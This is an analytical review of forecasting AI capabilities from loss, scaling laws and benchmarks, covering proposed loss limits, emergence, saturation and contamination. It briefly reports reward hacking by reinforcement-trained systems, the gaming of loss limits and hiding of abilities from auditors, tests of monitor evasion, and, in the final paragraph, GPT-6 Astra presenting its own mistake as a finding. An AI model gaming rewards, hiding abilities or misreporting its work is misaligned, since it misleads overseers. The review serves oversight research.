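Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained in response to OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the vertical axis, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

The objection would stand even if loss ranked every model correctly. In 2023 OpenAI knew that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and could have estimated what it would take to reach 0.76. But as far as anyone has shown, nobody wrote down that a model at 0.76 would produce groundbreaking mathematics. People added that label after seeing the model's work. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.70 to 0.68 has the same weakness, because "transformative" does not name an ability, and almost any impressive result would confirm it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made a similar complaint about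 the strong scaling hypothesis.

One possible reply from a scaling optimist is that hardly anybody had the chance to make such a prediction. OpenAI kept the figures private until November 2026, so outsiders could not have placed abilities on an axis they had never seen. This excuses outsiders but not OpenAI, which had the figures and could have recorded its expectations before each run.

A better reply is that a measure can be useful even if we can't predict particular abilities from it. A doctor who knows that a patient's blood pressure is rising can't say which organ will fail, or when, but has good reason to act. Similarly, a company that forecasts an unusually large drop in loss can expect a stronger model and prepare more thorough tests and stricter security before it arrives. Optimists can add that the published points now make interpolation possible. A new base model with a loss of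 0.80, trained on similar text, will probably perform somewhere between the existing models on either side.

These replies justify using loss as a warning, but they concede Yudkowsky's main point. Safety often depends heavily on which ability appears. A model that becomes better at proving theorems calls for different precautions from one that becomes better at breaking into computer networks, and a forecast loss of 0.70 is compatible with either. Interpolation also works only between known models, and the dangerous abilities are more likely to appear in later ones. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing a list of tasks it expects its next large model to master at the predicted loss before training it, then reporting how many of those predictions were correct.

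### Agreeing not to pass a level of loss

Pachocki wants developers to use loss to coordinate a slowdown. Each would adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes an industry unsettled by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and by a report that AI was speeding up AI research, which suggests that the timing was not accidental. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while.

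A company can check a limit on loss in advance, which is a clear advantage over a limit on test scores. If the limit were 0.70 and small runs predicted that the next model would reach 0.69, the company would know before spending the money that it had to shrink the run or wait. A limit on loss also covers more than a limit on compute, because a company with a better training recipe could stay far below a compute limit and still cross a loss limit. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred a loss limit for this reason, since much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

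Kaplan welcomes the sharing of loss data but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage summarises. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Companies can also change the loss figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A system that learns from rewards may find unintended ways to earn them, and more training gives it more opportunity to find them.

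Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability index taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measurements relate more directly than loss to what people fear. But a company can take the first two only after it has trained the model, and both depend on tests that may miss some of what the model can do.

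The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, examined a simple version of the proposal in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that this would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down.

Pachocki had already named four difficulties, and the group considers most of them manageable. One is that losses are hard to compare across companies, but a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Two others are that loss is detached from tests people can act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go, so it is hard to say how much a given reduction means. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the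 same fall would remove only 13%. Larsen and colleagues reply that these two problems affect when to impose a limit, and they think companies should slow down now in any case.

The fourth difficulty, progress outside pretraining, is more serious. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably then build smarter ones despite the limit.

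They also warn that a company could game training loss. Their deliberately silly example is a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing that letter is infinite, which would make it appear very weak. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones, and even an honest auditor would find some cases unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could distort the measurement. Auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

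Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while the limit holds, researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies could not fully use. If a company then broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, capabilities could jump to roughly where they would have been without the limit. Developers outside the agreement could also get the unused methods through theft or leaks. The group would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

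Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's post did not name one. A later jump would make the delay harmful only if the faster progress then did more harm than the extra time did good. They expect people to notice the most blatant gaming, and companies could amend the standard as they learned. Once a first limit existed, companies could extend it to post-training.

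## Predicting performance on particular tasks

Yudkowsky's complaint would be much weaker if developers could predict how well a planned model will do on particular tasks. Researchers have worked on this since about 2022, at first because large models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of published examples of emergent abilities, which it defines as those that appear only in larger models. By this definition, nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from small models. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance.

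GPT-3's performance on arithmetic problems jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, while that of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower it.

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame and proposed trying a different one. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 operations of training, so the obstacle had been scale rather than design.

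Techniques can be emergent too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results on mathematics word problems only in models trained with around 10^23 operations or more. Someone who had tested the technique only on smaller models would have concluded that it didn't work.

### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the per-step accuracy raised to the 20th power.

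| Accuracy on each step | Average steps correct, out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises gradually, while the last one rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so it has a 45% chance of scoring zero on a test of 1,000 questions. A tester who saw that score would record the ability as absent.

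Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on two of the arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they scored the GPT-3 models' same answers by the number of edits needed to correct each one, the jump became a smooth increase. When they instead kept the strict scoring and generated many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match a target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option highest. LaMDA's jumps under the second rule disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the options were from the truth. They also deliberately produced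 jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, they found that loss on the correct answers was already falling across small models whose scores were flat, but noted that this did not let them predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

The jump also matters to users, who usually need the whole task done. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an intruder who completes only 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a network does not get in. A model whose success rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 82% has become useful for something it could not do before, even if its accuracy on each step improved smoothly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether to call such an ability emergent. For forecasting,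 the label matters less than whether anyone could have predicted the change.

The smooth curve of per-step accuracy helps forecasters only if they measure it and can extend it precisely. If they predict 95% accuracy per step and the true figure is 97%, that small error grows over 20 steps into a forecast of 36% success when the model achieves 54%. The longer the task, the more exact the forecast has to be. The steps of real tasks are also not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and forecasters have to know in advance which task to break into steps.

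Some jumps in performance appear even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compares partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the argument about metrics had not fully explained emergence away.

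Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many published jumps were less mysterious than they had looked. But they rescored the answers of existing models, so they did not show that anyone could have forecast the jumps.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

A year later, Schaeffer and a largely different team took up that problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024). They studied multiple-choice exams, which seem like they should be easy to predict. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, they traced the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score.

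The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and calculates the correct answer's share of the remaining probability. The model gets one point if the correct answer has the largest share and none otherwise.

In an invented example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%, so it scores one. A larger model that has learned more about the subject gives the right answer 10%, but it gives one wrong option 15% and the other two 2% each. It scores zero, even though the probability of the right answer is five times higher.

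For each question, the team calculated how closely the models' results tracked their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, about 90% of questions showed a strong correlation (above 0.75) when the team used the raw probability of the correct answer. When they measured that probability relative to the listed options only, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further. A forecaster therefore needs to predict how much probability models will assign to the wrong options as well as the right one. The team found signs that this might be possible.

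The Brier score smoothed out the jumps in 2023, but it did not help here because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. A metric can change smoothly with scale and still be unpredictable. Averaging over many questions should help more, since a larger model that assigns more probability to a wrong answer on one question will often assign less to a wrong answer on another.

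### From compute to loss to score

Many forecasters first use a scaling law to predict the planned model's loss, then use a curve fitted to earlier models to convert that loss into a score on the task. The curve is usually S-shaped because scores start near the level of guessing, rise, and flatten out near the maximum.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested how well benchmark scores can be predicted, using models of 36 sizes and 11 designs that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. The researchers hid the results of the strongest models, fitted curves to the rest and compared the predictions with the hidden results. For overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. Predictions this accurate are useful for planning, but the error is nearly as large as the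 gap between Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU.

Performance on individual tasks was harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. Epoch AI also found that curves fitted only to weak models did not predict steep rises in performance, so the method only works once models have made some progress.

OpenAI had made a bolder attempt with GPT-4, skipping loss and going straight from compute to success at programming. HumanEval is a set of problems that each ask for a short function in the language Python. A model can try each one many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI fitted the formula

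−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training ended.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group and shows GPT-4's performance almost exactly on the predicted curve. Predictions for most other groups were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

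A correct forecast across a factor of 1,000, written down in advance, is impressive, but it covers less than it seems to. The formula works only if every model in the fit has solved every problem at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This excludes the problems on which a new ability would show up. Averaging logarithms also gives a different figure from the usual score. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%.

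OpenAI also described a task on which the trend in earlier models would have led to a wrong prediction for GPT-4. The task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted the 46 tasks in an earlier scaling study by how performance changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved along a smooth and predictable curve. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved abruptly.

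Small changes in the experiment could turn one pattern into another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. One known difference was that the first team offered fewer answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. Models trained on either of two large text collections followed the same curve on one test when researchers measured loss on web pages, but their results diverged widely when researchers measured it on computer code.

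The 39% figure probably depends partly on the range of loss that the tested models cover. In one of the two studies, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range. It showed a clearer trend in the other. Wider ranges might reveal smooth scaling in more tasks. Still, a developer who assumes that a randomly chosen task will scale smoothly is more likely to be wrong than right.

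Researchers at Apple have reported much better results by dropping the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method compounds errors, because any mistake about loss carries over into the score. They carried out 130 training runs and fitted a formula much like OpenAI's to overall accuracy, Q:

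−log Q = A/C^α

Here A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counted as zero.

Suppose a model scores 30% with 10^21 operations and 45% with 10^22. The negative logarithm of the score falls by about a third, from 1.20 to 0.80, and the formula assumes that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in operations. The formula therefore predicts 59% at 10^23 and 70% at 10^24. It also gives 16% at 10^20 and 6% at 10^19. These scores form an S-shaped curve, so a slow start followed by a steep rise can be consistent with the formula.

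Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points across 12 popular benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

This does not contradict Lourie and colleagues, because the Apple team extrapolated a short distance, held the training recipe constant and chose well-known benchmarks. It also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, as those results were too noisy. Its formula can predict performance once a model has started to succeed, but not when that will happen.

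### Learning from models that already exist

Most outsiders can't afford 130 training runs. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used public models instead in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 base models on eight standard benchmarks and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family of models, this factor rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though families differed in how much ability they got from the same amount of compute.

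This suggests a different way to forecast. The researchers measure each model on the common factors, fit an S-curve from those factors to weaker models' scores on a new task, and extend the curve to predict stronger models' scores. They tested this on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Their published errors correspond to typical misses of about 6 to 11 points, compared with 11 to 35 points for predictions from compute alone.

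The original charts showed only a handful of models spread over several orders of magnitude, so steep curves looked like sudden jumps. Plotting dozens of models showed that the curves were continuous.

Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent that carries out tasks over many rounds of action. The prediction was close on two agent benchmarks, although each test held out only one or two models. The researchers published their forecasting formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the four emergent tasks held up.

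The method's main limitation is that it only works on models that already exist, because placing a model on the common factors requires testing it. It can predict a model's results on an expensive test from its results on cheap ones, but a developer can't use it alone to predict what a planned model will do. Ruan and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to pretraining decisions. They also did not correct for benchmark questions that appeared in models' training data.

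Developers want to know what score they can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute followed by good post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered results for about 7,000 model versions and, for each of six benchmarks, estimated the score that only the best 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. At 10^24 operations, for example, the estimates were 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science.

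These limits were tested over time by fitting them to one period's models and checking them against the next period's, up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The limit for mathematics kept rising, as did the limit for following instructions, though by less. The mathematics limit may have risen most because mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning.

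Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute often scored lower than others with less, while the best results after post-training rose much more steadily with compute. Compute was therefore a better guide to what a company could achieve than to how any one model would perform. But they checked these limits only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so the stability they found over time is not evidence about larger models.

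### Luck

A model's score depends partly on chance, although the methods above assume that its size, data and training recipe determine it. A number called the seed determines the model's random initial parameters and usually the order of the training examples. Developers rarely train a large model with more than one seed, so they rarely see how much the seed affects the score.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models with hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, models trained with the same data and recipe split into one group that could handle the longer sums and another that mostly failed, with few in between.

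The team found a similar split in real language models. They randomised the last layers of Qwen2.5, a public model with 500 million parameters, and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs ended near 0% accuracy because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others reached 25% or more. A version with three times as many parameters reached about 25% or more every time. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the accuracy metric did not cause it. But random guessing would also score 25%, so this experiment is mostly about learning a test's format rather than its subject.

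*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when an ability appears during training. It uses five small Pythia models, each trained ten times with only the random seed changed. The ability to continue a repeated sequence, a simple task, appeared suddenly and at a different point in each run, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. All ten versions with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, and larger models tended to learn it earlier.

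The sudden gain came as the model learned new attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied these patterns into the version saved just before the gain, most of the ability appeared there. This is good evidence that the gain reflected a real change inside the model and was not produced by the scoring.

These results can reconcile the two sides of the dispute. The probability that a model learns an ability can rise smoothly with size, even though any single model either learns it or does not. Suppose the probability is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. A researcher who trains one of each has an 81% chance of seeing the small model fail and the large one succeed. In that case, the jump from failure to success is equally likely to appear between the small and medium models or between the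 medium and large ones, although nothing special happens at either point.

If this holds for frontier models, even a perfect formula could predict only the probability that a training run will produce some abilities. But the evidence comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and in both studies the larger models succeeded more reliably. Luck probably matters most for abilities that a model of a given size can barely learn.

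### Forecasting when small models fail

Most of these methods need small models that succeed at least occasionally. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how well models trained with less compute can predict a larger model's pass rate on one benchmark. The larger model was a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations. The forecasts were useful if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of that compute. When the fit used only models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

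One remedy is to measure partial progress in models that still fail a task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, show the model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps. The team's ranking of 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. In a separate test, the method extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of the alternatives.

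Another remedy is to make predictions during the training run. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks from its early scores and its losses on individual tokens. The average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves fitted to average loss. The network needs scores from the first fifth of the run, so developers can't use it before training starts.

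van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, attack the problem of zero scores most directly. They make the test easier by giving the models hints, and adjust how much help the hints provide. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In another it sees the whole solution with a share of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences each token that the weaker one writes. Small models that score nothing on the original problems then score something, which gives the researchers a trend to extend.

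Researchers found that extra hints and extra compute raise accuracy in similar ways, so they could fit one S-curve to both using small models with many levels of hints. They could then predict a large model's accuracy without hints by setting the hints to zero and the compute to that of the large model.

The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Without hints, Delphi models scored near zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 operations. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, the team predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 operations reduced the error by only one point. Across several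 model families and three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, using hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

Delphi forecast performance across a thousandfold increase in scale, starting from models that almost always fail, which the early work on emergence had implied nobody could do. The method requires problems that somebody has already solved, and the closest Delphi forecast also relied on a stronger model that had seen the solutions. Developers can meet these conditions for school mathematics but would struggle to meet them for a task that no person or model has yet completed. The largest Delphi model also used only about a thousandth of the compute of today's biggest training runs.

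### Which forecasts work

The back-tests differ in what they predict and how far ahead.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall benchmark scores (Epoch AI) | 10 times | 6 points on average |
| Twelve familiar benchmarks, same recipe (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points on average |
| Programming problems that smaller models sometimes solved (OpenAI) | At least 1,000 times | Very small on the published chart |
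| GSM8K without hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | 13 points |
| GSM8K with hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | Under 3 points |

If the next model uses the same recipe and perhaps ten times the compute, a developer can expect to forecast its average score over many tasks fairly well, or its score on a familiar benchmark where smaller models already make progress. Longer forecasts have succeeded when researchers found a way to measure progress before it showed up in ordinary scores. The second premise of the argument that scaling is blind is therefore too strong if it means that the effects of scale on abilities are wholly unpredictable.

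Forecasts are poor for individual tasks that nobody has shown to scale smoothly, for long tasks that require almost every step to be right, and for tasks that all the smaller models fail and that have no worked solutions. A dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, could easily have several of these features at once. Forecasts also become unreliable when a company changes how it trains its models. All of these methods require an existing test, so they can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

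## How benchmarks stop being informative

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score is of little use if the score no longer separates strong models from stronger ones, or if the benchmark measures something other than the ability it is named for. Both problems are common, and they are the main evidence that tests lag behind the models, which is the third premise of the argument that scaling is blind.

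### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, and so near the highest score anyone can expect, that it no longer shows which is best. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks, taken largely from the reports of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. For each benchmark, they compared the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models with the gap that chance alone could produce. Saturation was high in 29 of the 60, and very high in 14 of those.

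Chance matters because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. A model that would answer 90% of all such questions correctly may get a few more or a few fewer right on any particular 200. The usual margin of error, which allows for 95% of cases, is

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score and n the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 200 questions, the margin is about 4 points either way. If a second model scores 93%, its score is uncertain too, and the margin on the gap between them is 5.5 points. The gap itself is only 3 points, so nobody can tell from the two scores which model is better. To separate them, the test would need about 660 questions.

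Testers can sometimes learn more by comparing the two models question by question. On this test, the first model got 180 questions right and the second got 186. If the second model got the same 180 right plus six more, luck is an unlikely explanation, because six differences would all favour the same model only about once in 32 times by chance. If it got ten right that the first model missed, but missed four that the first got right, luck is quite plausible. Leaderboards usually publish only the totals, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

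Akhtar and colleagues convert the comparison into an index between 0 and 1:

index = exp(−(gap/standard error of the gap)²)

The standard error is the margin divided by 1.96. They call saturation high at 0.7 and very high at 0.9. To limit the influence of test size, they calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, which makes every test look less precise than it is. If the models with 93% and 90% were first and fifth, the index would be 0.92 by their method but 0.31 with the actual number of questions, which counts as moderate. The ordinary calculation would therefore give a total lower than 29.

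The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated when the top five models all score 30%. Akhtar and colleagues prefer to call this stagnation, since a new kind of model could make the benchmark useful again, but they admit that stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart in practice. Their result is best read as evidence that the leading models score close together on many popular tests, which can happen without the models having mastered the skills those tests cover.

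Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, though this follows partly from the formula used to measure saturation.

Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference to whether benchmarks stayed informative. Secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar questions, and a model that has truly improved will score higher on secret questions too. But only four of the benchmarks had private test sets, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Benchmarks written by experts stayed more informative than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on the whole, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the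 experts.

A saturated benchmark sets a rough lower limit on a model's ability but doesn't measure how far the model exceeds it. Models with similar scores on that benchmark may still differ widely on another test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best coding models up to March 2026 scored within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but were spread over 9.1 points on a test of graduate-level science.

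Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly models can improve on a test designed to last. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that its creators wrote the 2,500 questions because models were already scoring above 90% on exams such as MMLU. When they released the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* later reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which may account for some of the rise. The exam can still separate models, but scores have risen through most of its range in under two years.

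The exam's starting score of 8% was low partly because of how the organisers selected the questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), they tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. The same models would have scored higher on a random selection of equally advanced questions.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model is trained on test material, often by accident. People copy published benchmark questions into forums and code repositories, and developers later collect those pages for pretraining. Test material can also enter during post-training if a developer uses practice problems adapted from a well-known exam. A model that has memorised an answer gets the point whether or not it could have solved the problem, so its score is a poor guide to how it will do on new questions.

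The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on test questions is to search its training data for long strings of words that also appear in the test. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't run it because companies rarely release their training data. Outsiders instead look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. They can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word, or change the names and numbers in a problem and check whether accuracy falls. They can also compare scores on questions published before and after the developer collected the training data, although this works only if the two sets are equally hard.

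SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects, appears to be contaminated. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly depend on how much a model has trained on code from those projects. OpenAI also found that some of the automatic checks reject working solutions. Contamination can therefore raise scores while faulty checks lower them, and nobody can correct the scores without knowing the size of each effect.

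Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. But the contest has only 30 problems a year, so the margin of error for a model that scores 90% is about 11 points. Moderate inflation in any one model's score would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI tested a related worry, that a model may do well on a task because its training data covered the task heavily. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a benchmark based on Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that is nearly ten years old. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. It then played the sequel, which came out in 2026 and about which it had much less information, and won 35% of games at the hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, since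 top human players win about 95% of the time rather than 85%. Even so, a model that depended entirely on published advice about the old game would probably have done badly at the new one.

### Whether a score measures what it is named after

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it claims to measure. A test can lack it even if it is new, secret and hard. Mathematics questions make up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, although its name suggests a test of everything people know. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), which reports that figure, adds that the exam shows almost nothing about which model would be best for work in writing, project management or customer service.

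*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, describes studies in which scores shifted drastically after researchers reworded questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems. The names don't affect the arithmetic, so the original scores must have measured something besides arithmetic ability.

Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use latent-factor models, which assume that a few hidden traits, together with measurement error, produce people's results on many tests. When results on several tests rise and fall together, psychologists attribute the correlation to a shared trait.

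Kearns argues that this approach goes wrong with language models because they vary so much in size. Suppose a researcher tests children aged four to sixteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and running. Older children do better at all three, so a latent-factor model yields one powerful general trait, which is really age. Among language models, the number of parameters plays the role of age.

Kearns makes the same criticism of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's observational scaling laws, arguing that their measure of general ability mostly measures model size. Their method also doesn't account for measurement error, so it can count quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

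Kearns's own model combines the two approaches. A language model's size predicts its capabilities, as in a scaling law, and those capabilities predict its scores with some error, as in a latent-factor model. In the example of the children, this is like first working out how well children of each age usually do, then asking which skills go together among children who are ahead or behind for their age.

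Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open models. The combined version fitted the data better than the latent-factor model, after allowing for complexity, and unlike that model had no dominant factor representing size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws.

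This method is a promising way to extract abilities from unreliable tests, but it is hard to apply to frontier models because it requires each model's size, which companies such as OpenAI keep secret. Statistics alone also can't identify which ability a factor measures. If scores on five mathematics tests rise together, the cause could be mathematical reasoning or skill at answering exam questions, and only performance on some other kind of mathematical work would show which.

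Many benchmarks may have more basic faults. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks, verifying one and judging three flawed. The other four did not provide enough information for a verdict.

### Scores and real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, judging the results by whether a colleague would accept them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing charts, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for its staff.

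Work that meets 65% of a task's requirements still fails the task, and the missing part may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The experiment was competently run in most respects, but this mistake made its conclusion worthless.

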